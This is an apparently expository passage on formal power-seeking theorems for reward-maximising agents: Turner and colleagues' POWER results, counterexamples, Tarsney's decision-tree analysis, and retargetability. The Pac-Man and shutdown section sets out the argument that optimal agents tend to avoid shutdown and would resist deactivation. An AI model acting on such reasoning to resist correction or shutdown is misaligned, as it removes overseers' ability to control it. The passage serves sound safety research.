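Proposition 6.6 states that if the options at one state contain a copy of those at another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward distributions, at every γ from 0 to 1. The distributions must have bounded rewards, which guarantees that the average in the definition of POWER exists, as Turner explains in a comment on *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*.

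To prove the proposition, call the states *poor* and *rich*, and let φ be the swap that makes the copy. An agent's score doesn't change if one moves both its visits and the rewards by the same swap. So whatever an agent in *poor* can score under R, an agent in *rich* can score under φ·R. The present state's reward, which POWER leaves out, also matches. Every option begins with a visit to the present state, so φ must exchange *poor* and *rich*. Averaging over D gives

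POWER_D(*poor*) ≤ POWER_φ·D(*rich*)

The same argument works if one starts from φ·D. Applying the swap twice restores D, so

POWER_φ·D(*poor*) ≤ POWER_D(*rich*)

Now suppose that D favours the poorer state, so that POWER_D(*rich*) < POWER_D(*poor*). Putting the three inequalities in a row gives

POWER_φ·D(*poor*) ≤ POWER_D(*rich*) < POWER_D(*poor*) ≤ POWER_φ·D(*rich*)

The first quantity is smaller than the last, so φ·D favours *rich*. Every distribution D that favours *poor* therefore has a partner φ·D in the same orbit that favours *rich*. No two share a partner, because applying φ to the partner recovers the original. So at least as many members of each orbit favour *rich* as favour *poor*.

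To illustrate the chain, suppose one reward function assigns 0.9 to *lower left*, 0.2 to *upper left*, 0.5 to *lower right* and 0.6 to *upper right*, with γ = 0.9.

| | POWER of *lower left* | POWER of *lower right* |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| After the swap | 0.553 | 0.900 |

The original reward function favours the left, and its partner favours the right. The four numbers, in the order the proof uses them, are 0.553, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9.

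Some reward functions favour the right without having a partner that favours the left. If both lower states are worth 0.5 and both upper states 0.9, the swap leaves the reward function unchanged. *Lower right* then has POWER 0.9, compared with 0.71 for *lower left*, because the agent can't stay in *upper left*.

The proposition has a second part for cases like this one, where the richer state has a useful option outside the copy. If γ is strictly between 0 and 1, it is then false that the poorer state has at least as much POWER for most distributions. The proof uses independent rewards drawn from the same continuous distribution, which give the richer state strictly more POWER. The joint distribution of these rewards is the only one in its orbit, so the richer state has more POWER for every distribution in that orbit. The two states can still tie in other orbits, such as when every state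 has the same reward.

These majorities don't combine because, as Turner and colleagues point out, the members of an orbit that agree with one comparison need not be those that agree with another. By the proposition, the terminal state has at most as much POWER as *lower left* for most distributions, and *lower left* has at most as much as *lower right* for most distributions. It doesn't follow that most distributions put all three states in that order. Likewise, if an agent faces several choices in turn, a majority for keeping options open at each choice considered separately doesn't establish a majority for doing so at all of them.

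### From states to actions

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions available in the same state. Say that the agent at s can take the richer action a or the poorer action b. List the visit distributions from s for all policies that take a there, and make a second list for all policies that take b. If the first list contains a copy of the second, two conclusions are available, each with a condition of its own:

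- For most bounded reward distributions, a seeks at least as much POWER as b, provided that the agent can't return to s after taking b.
- For most reward distributions of any kind, a has at least as high an optimality probability as b, provided that the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and b only by taking a or b at s, or an action with identical effects.

An action's optimality probability is the probability that it is optimal for a reward function drawn from the distribution. For a single reward function, this probability is 1 if the action is optimal and 0 if it isn't. Both conclusions hold at every γ from 0 to 1.

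The left/right environment meets all the conditions. Each side has an entrance state, which the POWER calculations for the lower states could ignore. Swapping the two entrances, the two lower states and the two upper states turns everything the agent can do after going left into something it can do after going right. The agent can't return to the start, and it can reach each side only by choosing that side. Going right therefore tends to seek more POWER and tends to be optimal. The agent can also settle in *upper right*, an option with no counterpart on the left, so neither claim holds for going left when γ is between 0 and 1.

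The condition about returning is needed because a policy always takes the same action in the same state. If the agent could come back to s after taking b, every policy on the list for b would have to take b again, but POWER allows the agent to take a different action when it returns.

For example, suppose a junction has doors to a west lobby, an east lobby and an east room. The west lobby leads to a terminal west room and back to the junction, and the east lobby leads to the east room, also terminal, and back to the junction. An agent that always picks the west lobby at the junction can settle in the west room or go back and forth forever, and the same is true for the east lobby and the east room. Exchanging west and east therefore turns one set of options into the other. If the proposition applied, each lobby would have more POWER than the other for equally many reward functions in every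 orbit. But this fails for the orbit of ten reward functions that give 1 to two of the five states and 0 to the rest. For any γ between 0 and 1, the west lobby has more POWER for three of them, the east lobby has more for two, and the other five are ties. The difference arises because an agent in the west lobby can reach the east room in two moves, through the junction, while an agent in the east lobby needs three moves to reach the west room.

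The second condition ensures that the agent's other actions don't affect the comparison between a and b. The proof again swaps rewards so that a reward function favouring b becomes one favouring a. This works only if the swap doesn't also improve some third action. The condition guarantees this by requiring that no third action can lead to the states whose rewards change.

Suppose one door leads to a study and another to a library, both terminal. These two actions have matching options. A third door leads to a gallery, from which the agent must go on to the library. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the study door is optimal for 48% of reward functions, the library door for 33% and the gallery door for 18%. When the gallery has a higher reward than the library, going through the gallery is better than going straight to the library. The study has no such alternative route, so its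 door is optimal more often than the library door, even though the two rooms' rewards have the same distribution.

Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would leave the robot with fewer options, so they suggest that optimal policies tend not to do so. This doesn't imply that the vase is safe, because the robot can still break it later. If a perfectly patient robot should end up with the vase whole under a reward function, then swapping the rewards of the whole and broken versions of every state gives another reward function under which it should end up with the vase broken.

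### Perfectly patient agents

An exact match at every γ is a strict requirement, because even one extra step of delay rules it out. In the earlier example, *fork* leads directly to two terminal states, while *passage* leads to three others through *hall*. An agent at *passage* always arrives a step later, so the options at *passage* don't contain a copy of those at *fork*. Proposition 6.6 therefore can't apply, and *fork* had more POWER at γ = 0.5 when rewards were independent and uniform.

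At γ = 1 a finite delay no longer matters, so Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which give the long-run share of time a policy spends in each state. Multiplying a visit distribution by 1−γ makes its entries add up to 1, and letting γ approach 1 then gives the recurrent state distribution. Any state that the agent visits only a finite number of times has a share of 0.

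The candy example has three recurrent state distributions from *start*: all the time in *candy*, all in *chocolate* or all in *hug*. In the left/right environment, an agent that alternates between the two left states spends half its time in each. The average reward of a recurrent state distribution **d** is **d**ᵀ**r**, and a policy is average-optimal if it maximizes average reward from every state.

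Proposition 6.12 is the counterpart of Proposition 6.6 for recurrent state distributions. As before, a distribution is useful if it is strictly the best for some reward function. If the distributions available from one state contain a copy of the useful ones from another, the first state has at least as much POWER at γ = 1 for most bounded reward distributions. If the first state also has a useful distribution outside the copy, the opposite claim is false. *Passage* now meets the condition relative to *fork*, because swapping the two terminal states beyond *fork* with two of the three beyond *hall* produces the copy. With independent uniform rewards, POWER at γ = 1 is 3/4 for *passage* and 2/3 for *fork*.

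*Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering* describes this condition in terms of the cycles in which policies end. Each final cycle available from the weaker state corresponds to a different one available from the stronger state, which has additional cycles. The post also summarises the results as showing that, for at least half the permutations of a distribution, power-seeking is optimal with probability at least one half. This is correct when the agent has only two actions, but with more, the favoured action might be optimal for only 20% of reward functions and the action it is compared with for 10%.

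Theorem 6.13 concerns where optimal agents end up. Suppose two sets of recurrent state distributions are available from the same state, and the larger contains a copy of the smaller. Suppose also that no useful recurrent state distribution outside the two sets spends any time in the states they use. Then, for most reward distributions, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller to contain an average-optimal recurrent state distribution. In the fork example, the three terminal states beyond *passage* form the larger set and the two beyond *fork* form the smaller. If the five terminal states all have different rewards, the best one lies beyond *passage* in three fifths of the permutations of those rewards.

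The requirement of non-overlapping states has the same purpose as the second condition of Proposition 6.9. Suppose an agent can stay forever in A, stay forever in B, or alternate between B and a third state, E. Swapping A and B turns staying in one into staying in the other, but the two aren't equally likely to be best. Alternating is better than staying in B whenever E has the higher reward, and it doesn't help an agent that prefers A. With independent uniform rewards, A is best with probability 5/12, B with probability 1/3, and alternating with probability 1/4. The theorem doesn't apply because alternating uses B.

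Corollary 6.14 covers a common case in which overlap can't occur. Suppose the agent can be certain of reaching either of two states and staying there. Then, for most reward distributions, at least one of the other recurrent state distributions is average-optimal with at least as high a probability as staying in the first state is. The smaller set here contains only the option of staying in the first state, and the larger set contains all the other recurrent state distributions. Swapping the two states makes the copy, and no options lie outside the two sets to interfere. If the agent can also be certain of reaching a third state and staying there, the reverse claim is false.

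A single swap proves only that staying in the given state isn't optimal for most permutations of a reward function. The majority for which another choice is optimal can be much larger than a single swap shows. For example, if an agent can choose among 1,000 terminal states with different rewards, each state is the best in only one of every thousand permutations. Turner's dissertation includes later results that prove larger majorities.

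### Pac-Man and shutdown

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but remove the game's scoring, so that any state can have any reward. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final screen. In their example, going left means dying at once, while the other directions keep thousands of recurrent state distributions reachable.

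By the corollary, average-optimal players tend not to end up on the particular "game over" screen to the left. That screen is terminal, so they can't visit it and then leave. So for most reward functions, a perfectly patient player shouldn't go left, even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

This doesn't mean the player will try to eat pellets, clear the maze or even survive. Every later death produces its own final screen, and a reward function may give its highest reward to one of those screens. A player with that reward function should stay alive now so that it can die later in the right position. The corollary also doesn't determine which of the other directions the player should take.

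Models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a terminal state, so the same argument applies to it. If the agent can avoid shutdown and be certain of reaching and staying in some other state instead, average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues extrapolate that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them "if physically possible".

The argument depends on terminal states being impossible to leave. A robot can stand still in the centre of a room indefinitely, so the corollary implies that it tends not to stay there forever, though it may still cross the centre many times on its way elsewhere. If people could switch a robot back on, being off would be more like standing in the centre of the room. The corollary would then imply that the robot tends not to stay off forever, but not that it tends to avoid being off for a while.

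Theorem 6.13 also does not determine what an agent does on the way to its destination. Turner and colleagues therefore focus on forks where two actions lead to sets of recurrent state distributions with no states in common. If the set reached by one action contains a copy of the set reached by the other, the first action tends to be average-optimal (Theorem 6.13) and to seek more POWER (Proposition 6.12). They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. When several actions lead to some of the same destinations, the two results need not favor the same action.

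### Which environments have the symmetries

Exact copies are most likely in environments with repeated parts. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that moves reliably among three similar rooms. Its position is a room number and a place within that room, so changing the number turns any routine in one room into the same routine in another. If the robot had to choose between a one-way door into one room and a one-way door into the other two, the second door would lead to a copy of everything behind the first.

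The symmetry can still hold when outcomes are random, provided the probabilities match on both sides. Suppose going left leads to A with probability 0.9 and to A′ with probability 0.1, while going right offers a choice of two gambles with the same probabilities but different terminal states. One can still swap A and A′ with the corresponding outcomes of either gamble.

Irregular randomness usually prevents a match, because a permutation can move numbers between states but can't change them. If the ghosts in Pac-Man moved at random, a player who didn't die at once could rarely be certain of reaching any particular final screen. Dying on the left would give a recurrent state distribution with a single entry of 1, and the other directions might offer no distribution that matches it. In that case the corollary would not apply, even though staying alive would still leave far more options.

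The results can also be false when the match is close but not exact. In the earlier choice between A on the left and either B or C on the right, suppose a perfectly patient agent aiming for B or C lands in the other one 1% of the time. When rewards are independent and uniform, this only lowers the share of reward functions for which right is best from about 67% to about 66%.

But suppose one state has a reward of −1 and the other two have 0. If A has the −1, going right is better. If B or C has it, going left avoids it completely, while going right gives an average reward of −0.01. Left is therefore better for two of the three reward functions in this orbit. Without the 1% error, right would be better for one and the other two would be ties. This comparison gives a loss of 0.01 the same weight as a loss of 1, so a tiny change in the environment can reverse the result for such an orbit. Turner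 and colleagues leave for future work the case where sets of recurrent state distributions are almost similar.

### Agents that are not quite perfectly patient

Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 cover every γ. The results for γ = 1 extend only partly to smaller γ. Because POWER is continuous in γ, strict comparisons of POWER between actions still hold when γ is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the reward distribution.

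Turner and colleagues don't prove the same for optimality. An average-optimal policy can waste any finite amount of time, since that doesn't affect its long-run average reward. At γ = 0.999, wasting time lowers the discounted return, so an action can be average-optimal without being optimal. They suggest connecting the two kinds of optimality as future work.

In simple cases, the probability that waiting is optimal changes smoothly with γ. In the candy example with independent uniform rewards, it is 1/2 + γ/6, which is 65% at γ = 0.9 and 2/3 at γ = 1. Even in this example, no single value of γ below 1 is high enough for every reward function. If *candy* is worth 0.6, *chocolate* is worth 0.6001, and *wait* and *hug* are worth 0, waiting is optimal only when γ is above about 0.9998.

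Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would usually do best to gain power by gathering resources, at the expense of anyone else in the environment. None of the theorems involves resources or other agents. To derive the part about gathering resources from the results above, one would have to show that an agent's options with more resources contain an exact copy of its options with fewer. The proofs require this state-by-state match, so it isn't enough that having more money usually lets a person do more.

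## When the more powerful action is not the one most reward functions favour

In the candy example, waiting leads to more POWER than taking the candy, and it is also optimal for most reward functions. These don't always go together, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues give an environment where most reward functions favour the action that leads to less POWER. The implications of their example depend on what the reward distribution represents.

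### What a reward distribution can stand for

A reward distribution D can describe an observer's uncertainty about an agent's reward function. Engineers may know which building a robot will work in but not the exact reward it will optimise, or a researcher may want to reason about machines that nobody has built yet. The agent knows its reward function, but the observer doesn't, so the observer wants to know an action's optimality probability, which is the probability that the action is optimal for a reward function drawn from D.

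D can also describe what an agent doesn't know about its own reward function, as in the delayed specification game. Such an agent averages over D because it has no better information, and it would often act differently if it knew more.

D can instead be a set of test goals, which requires no uncertainty. A decathlon scores athletes on ten events to find the best all-rounder, and the weight of each event isn't an estimate of how likely the athlete is to need that skill. The auxiliary reward functions in AUP are test goals, since the agent never pursues them. D plays the same role in POWER when POWER is used to measure the ability to achieve goals in general.

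| What D stands for | Question | Results that use it |
|---|---|---|
| An observer's ignorance of the agent's goal | How likely is this action to be optimal? | Theorem 6.13, Corollary 6.14 and the part of Proposition 6.9 about optimality |
| The agent's ignorance of its own goal | What should the agent do before it finds out? | Theorems 2.7 and 2.9, Propositions 2.8 and 3.3 |
| A set of test goals | How much could the agent achieve from here? | Propositions 6.6 and 6.12 and the part of Proposition 6.9 about POWER |

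POWER also appears in Theorem 2.7, but there D is the agent's own belief, so POWER is the reward the agent expects to collect after the reveal.

One situation can call for several distributions over reward functions. For example, a firm that has told its robot to sort parcels may know the robot's reward function exactly and still use a thousand test goals to measure what else the robot could do.

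Multiplying a reward function by 100 doesn't change which policies are optimal for it, so it has no effect on optimality probabilities, but it makes that reward function count 100 times as much in POWER. The extra weight is correct for an uncertain agent if the larger numbers mean that more is at stake. Someone choosing test goals sets the size of the rewards to decide how much each goal counts towards the score.

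### A detour for most reward functions

In the counterexample, rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, the first action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the second to a state with POWER 2/3, but the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability only 1/3.

Adding one move to the candy example gives an environment with the same numbers. Suppose an agent in *candy* can still stay there forever, but can now also leave for *wait* and go on from there to *chocolate* or *hug*. A perfectly patient agent in *candy* can then end up in any of three states, so the POWER of *candy* rises from 1/2 to 3/4. *Wait* still leads to only two of them and has POWER 2/3, so taking the candy now seeks more POWER than waiting does.

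The new move doesn't change what a patient agent at *start* should do. If *candy* has the highest reward of the three, the agent should go there and stay. Otherwise it should end up in *chocolate* or *hug*, and either route passes through *wait*. Stopping at *candy* first delays its arrival by one step, during which it collects less reward than it would at its destination. *Candy* is the best of the three for only a third of reward functions and a detour for the rest. This is Proposition B.1: an action can seek more POWER than another and still have a lower optimality probability.

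The agent doesn't need to be perfectly patient. Let c be the reward of *candy*, and let w be the weighted average reward an agent collects if it goes to *wait* and then to the better of *chocolate* and *hug*:

w = (1−γ)R(*wait*) + γ max(R(*chocolate*), R(*hug*))

The agent should take the candy and never leave if c is larger than w, and go straight to *wait* if w is larger. Apart from ties, taking the candy and then leaving is never optimal, because any reason to leave *candy* is also a reason not to go there. Waiting is therefore optimal with the same probability as before, 1/2 + γ/6. But the new move raises the POWER of *candy* to 2/3 + γ²/12, which is also the POWER of *start*. At γ = 0.9, *candy* has POWER 0.734 and *wait* has 0.667, yet waiting is optimal for 65% of reward functions.

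So a move can add to a state's POWER even if no optimal agent starting from *start* needs to use it. The POWER of *candy* measures how well agents could do once there, including agents whose reward functions gave them no reason to go.

Proposition B.4 extends the result from a single distribution to tendencies across orbits, showing that an action can tend to seek more POWER without tending to be optimal. At γ = 1, an agent in *candy* can reach every long-run outcome that an agent in *wait* can, so *candy* has at least as much POWER for every bounded reward distribution. But under independent uniform rewards, taking the candy is optimal with probability 1/3, against 2/3 for waiting. Since that distribution is the only one in its orbit, taking the candy does not tend to be optimal.

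These results count an action as optimal at γ = 1 if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, so a single wasted step matters, whereas an average-optimal agent can ignore any finite delay. Taking the candy is average-optimal for every reward function because the agent can still reach the best of the three states afterwards. Waiting is average-optimal for only two thirds of reward functions.

The symmetry theorems don't contradict the example. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply because it requires an exact copy, and the route to *chocolate* through *candy* is one step too long. Theorem 6.13 correctly implies that patient agents tend to end up in *chocolate* or *hug* rather than *candy*, but both actions now lead there.

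### Averages and majorities

The average and the majority can favour different actions, as the following example shows. The rewards of *wait* and *start* stay at 0.2 and 0, while *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* receive the rewards 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 in all six possible arrangements. The table gives the best score after each first move at γ = 0.9. Each of the first three rows covers two of the six arrangements.

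| Reward of *candy* | Better of *chocolate* and *hug* | Score after taking the candy | Score after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 8.10 | 5.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 7.26 | 7.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 7.08 | 7.47 |
| Average | | 7.48 | 6.66 |

Waiting is better in four of the six arrangements, but never by more than 0.39. In the other two, taking the candy is better by 3.06. An agent that wrongly takes the candy loses w − c for one step and can then correct the mistake. An agent that wrongly waits can't go back, so it loses c − w on every step. POWER is a mean, so it reflects the size of these differences, whereas optimality probability only measures how often each action is best.

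Going to the state with more POWER can be optimal for only a minority of reward functions, even when the agent can reach either state directly. Suppose an agent must choose between two terminal states, one that is always worth 0.5 per step and another that is worth 10 per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The second state has POWER 1, twice that of the first, but going to the first is optimal with probability 0.9.

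### An agent that learns its reward after moving

Suppose D describes the agent's own uncertainty about its reward function, which it learns just after its first move. Neither paper covers this case in the detour environment, so what follows is an inference from their combined results.

With independent uniform rewards, every state has the same expected reward. Proposition 2.8 of Turner and colleagues then implies that the agent should maximise its POWER at the time of the reveal, which means taking the candy. But if agents drew their reward functions from the same distribution and knew them from the start, 65% of them would wait when γ = 0.9. The share approaches two thirds as γ approaches 1.

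The uninformed agent should also take the candy if the reveal comes later. It can stay in *candy* and keep a POWER of 0.734 until the reveal, while an agent that goes to *wait* has to pick a terminal state on the next step and is left with a POWER of 1/2. When the agent in *candy* learns its reward function, there is a 65% chance that it should leave. In those cases it would have done better to go straight to *wait*, but it could not have known that at the start.

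The disagreement can be much more lopsided. Suppose that exactly one of *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* is worth 1 per step and all other states are worth 0. The rewarded state is *candy* with probability q, and the other two are equally likely. Expected rewards now differ between states, so Proposition 2.8 doesn't apply, but we can compare the scores directly. At γ = 0.9, taking the candy scores 9 if *candy* is the rewarded state and 7.29 if it isn't, while waiting scores 0 if *candy* is the rewarded state and 8.1 if it isn't.

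When q is 1/3, taking the candy is worth 7.86 on average and waiting is worth 5.4. In the original example, where the agent couldn't leave *candy*, taking it was worth only 3, so being able to leave reverses the uninformed agent's choice. The agent should take the candy whenever q is above about 8%. If q is 10%, 90% of fully informed agents would wait, but an agent that is about to be informed should take the candy. At γ = 0.99 the threshold falls to about 1%.

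An observer who knows that an agent is uncertain about its goal therefore shouldn't predict its behaviour from optimality probabilities. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the observer would expect the agent to wait with probability 65%, but it is certain to take the candy.

The statement that agents have reason to seek power can mean two things, each with its own proof. For agents that know their goals, it means that most reward functions favour powerful actions, and the proof requires an environment with the right symmetries. For agents that will learn their goals later, it means that POWER is part of the score they should maximise. This second proof holds in any finite MDP. It also determines what the agent should do given its particular D, whereas the symmetry theorems only describe majorities.

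An objection to one claim may not apply to the other. Randomly moving ghosts can destroy the symmetries in Pac-Man, but a player who will be told later which final screen to aim for still has a reason to stay alive. Conversely, a robot given its complete reward function at the start has no reason to prepare for later instructions, but it may still seek power if that helps it achieve its goal.

### When the answers coincide

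The original candy example has no detour because an agent that takes the candy can never reach *chocolate* or *hug*. The same is true of any fork between regions that share no long-run outcomes, because an agent that wants a particular outcome has to choose the action that leads to it. So if the outcomes in one region contain a copy of those in the other, Proposition 6.12 and Theorem 6.13 both favour the larger region at γ = 1.

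With independent uniform rewards, a perfectly patient agent that learns its reward function right after such a choice should also choose the larger region. In the earlier example, *passage* leads to three terminal states and *fork* leads to two, so 60% of informed agents should take *passage*, and so should the uninformed agent. But if the agent learns its reward function only after it has had to enter a terminal state, its POWER at that time is 1/2 on either route. The uninformed agent then has no reason to prefer *passage*, although 60% of informed agents still do.

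For agents that aren't perfectly patient, Proposition 6.9 requires a stricter match, and the left/right environment meets that requirement in favour of going right. If rewards are independent and uniform, an agent waiting to learn its reward function should also go right. Until it learns the function, it can stay in *lower right*, where it has more POWER than it could have on the left.

This agreement depends on the agent's own D. Knowing that most members of an orbit favour going right doesn't help an uncertain agent whose D is one of the exceptions. If it already has good reason to think the left side is valuable, *lower left* can have more POWER than *lower right* under its beliefs, and it may do better to go left. There are no exceptions when rewards are independent and uniform, but an agent's real beliefs about what is valuable may not be that symmetric.

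## Results without Markov decision processes or optimal policies

The theorems so far concern agents that always choose optimally to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, which few real agents do. Some later results drop the rewards and the discounting, while others don't assume that agents choose optimally.

### Power in decision trees

Tarsney replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree. At some points in the tree the agent makes a choice, at others chance determines the next branch, and every path ends in an outcome. The agent cares only about the outcome. It maximises expected utility, using a utility function that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. An outcome's utility doesn't have to be a sum of rewards collected along the path, so the agent can value outcomes in any way.

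A strategy for the whole tree determines the probability of each outcome. Tarsney calls a list of these probabilities a lottery. The agent's options at any point are the lotteries it can still bring about, including those it gets by choosing between strategies at random.

To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goal, Tarsney imagines drawing its utility function from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

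- Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities in a different order.
- The distribution gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions that has non-zero volume.
- The probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero, since an agent that is indifferent to everything has no goal.

He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or uniform. The first condition means that the distribution is the only member of its orbit, so his results concern probabilities rather than counts of permutations.

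A "random agent" has a utility function drawn this way and tosses a coin if two options are equally good. Tarsney asks which ways of ranking situations by power would predict its choices. A ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

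The simplest way to rank situations by power is by inclusion. One situation has at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other offers, and strictly more if it also offers others. Suppose one path leads to outcome A, while a second lets the agent pick A or B. An agent that prefers B takes the second path, and an agent that prefers A is equally likely to take either. Ignoring exact ties between A and B, an agent equally likely to prefer either outcome takes the second path three times out of four.

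By Proposition 1, having strictly more power by inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. With the larger set of lotteries, the agent can do anything it could have done with the smaller set, so it never does worse. It sometimes does better because the larger set contains a lottery that the smaller set lacks. The smaller set is closed and convex, because the agent can mix its strategies in any proportions, so some utility function ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. All sufficiently similar utility functions do the same, and by the second condition, the set of these functions has positive probability. A random agent therefore sometimes strictly prefers the larger set and never strictly prefers the smaller one. The extra lotteries may be of no use to the agent, so it isn't certain to choose the larger set.

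Interiority is more demanding because it requires every lottery in the smaller set to lie in the interior of the larger set. The agent could then shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, and the resulting lottery would still be available. Suppose a fixed path gives outcomes A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each, while a flexible path lets the agent choose one outcome to have probability 0.4 and gives the other two 0.3 each. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C has an expected utility of 0.5 on the fixed path and 0.55 on the flexible one, where it would choose A.

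Proposition 2 states that interiority is absolutely convergent. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, it can improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the improved lottery is still in the larger set. The larger set is therefore better for every utility function except those that assign every outcome the same value. This is the strongest possible sense in which an option can be useful whatever the agent wants.

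Gallow has objected that power is trivially useful under some definitions. Tarsney replies that his results also show that an agent may give up something else or take a risk to get power. For example, the agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 would give up the fixed path for a gamble with up to a 9% chance of the worst outcome and the flexible path otherwise.

Tarsney uses the two relations to explain some familiar instrumental goals. A dead agent has no choices, so it has only one lottery. If it had survived, it could have got roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives more power by inclusion and typically by interiority too. Free information can't remove any lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns. This connects the result to Good's theorem. Money and energy increase power by interiority if they help with every goal, though Tarsney admits that this requires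 much idealisation.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither relation will apply often. Interiority can't apply if the agent in the weaker situation can rule out even one outcome. Tarsney therefore considers permuted inclusion, which resembles the copy condition for MDPs. One situation has at least as much power as another if some rearrangement of the outcomes turns every lottery available in the second into one available in the first.

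Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent (Proposition 3). Since all rearrangements of the utilities are equally likely, a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its rearranged copy as the other way round. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive, so the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one. But the agent may be no more likely to choose the larger set, as Tarsney shows with a choice between going up and going down.

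| Option | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then choose left | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then choose right | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down has strictly more power by permuted inclusion, because swapping A and B turns going up into going down and left. But an agent goes up if it prefers A and down if it prefers B, and these preferences are equally likely. The extra option on the right benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

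This can't happen if the rearranged lotteries lie in the interior of the larger set. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the situation with more power. The agent may still choose the one with less power if that happens to give it a better chance of the outcome it wants.

### Situations that power cannot rank

None of these relations ranks every pair of situations. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could be even weakly convergent.

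His example works with three or more outcomes. Suppose there are three, and an agent can either eliminate one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. The table gives the best expected utility for each option.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Eliminate one | Boost one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
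| Independent and uniform (average) | 0.625 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses to eliminate the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses to make the one good outcome more likely. A distribution can meet all three conditions and produce almost only agents of the first kind, or almost only agents of the second. So the conditions alone don't determine which option a random agent is more likely to choose. That depends on how its utilities are distributed. If the utilities are independent and uniform, for example, two thirds of agents choose to eliminate an outcome.

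POWER can rank any two states only because someone has to supply a reward distribution first.

Tarsney thinks power predicts an agent's choices better when the agent has a chance of absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximiser could not be in a better situation than having absolute power. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change. Suppose an agent faces three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, but could gain the ability to make any one of them 99% likely. It would accept almost a 50% chance of the worst outcome to get that ability.

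The results would predict much less about AI systems in a world like the present one. Even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they may want, such as a quiet private life.

An agent may also dislike seeking power in itself. No ranking could then be absolutely convergent, because a strong enough aversion would outweigh any benefit. Tarsney suggests that the weaker forms of convergence might survive, since an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to expect an aversion to power more than an attraction to it. But he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and their values may predictably make them uninterested in power.

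### Agents that don't know the best policy

Tarsney's agents still choose perfectly. Turner and colleagues explain in an appendix to their 2021 paper why assuming perfect choice can make power misleading. Some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win the lottery.

They propose a version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge. Let pol(R, γ) be the best policy the agent knows about for reward function R and discount rate γ. For γ between 0 and 1, the new definition amounts to replacing the optimal value with the value of that policy:

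POWER^pol_D(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[V^{pol(R,γ)}_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

One example has an astronomical number of actions. At the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right there are three terminal states, but only one action leads to each of the first two, and all the rest lead to the third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random would soon find both terminal states on the left and the third one on the right, but it would almost certainly never find the other two.

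With independent uniform rewards and a perfectly patient agent, POWER under the new definition has the following values.

| What the agent knows | POWER at the start | POWER on the left | POWER on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that doesn't know the rare actions has more power on the left, although the right has more under the original definition. The agent can also gain power without moving, by learning more about its environment. Calculating this version of POWER requires a model of the agent as well as the environment, and we can no longer use the symmetry theorems to determine which state has more POWER.

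### Redirecting a decision procedure

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found that the earlier theorems depend on a property they call retargetability, rather than on optimality. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its parameters, such as the agent's utility function, can redirect its choices.

The paper illustrates this with a simplified Pac-Man game that has three final outcomes. Going left means dying to a ghost, while going right lets the player reach either a cherry or an apple. One decision procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost if the number is 1 and a fruit otherwise. The number has nothing to do with what the player wants, but changing it from 1 to any other value redirects the choice from the ghost to a fruit, so five of the six settings lead to a fruit.

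More generally, let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let θ be the parameter. The procedure is retargetable from A to B by n permutations if, for every θ that makes A more likely than B:

- each of the n permutations turns θ into a setting that makes B more likely than A
- each new setting is one that the procedure allows
- different permutations never produce the same new setting, even if they start from different values of θ.

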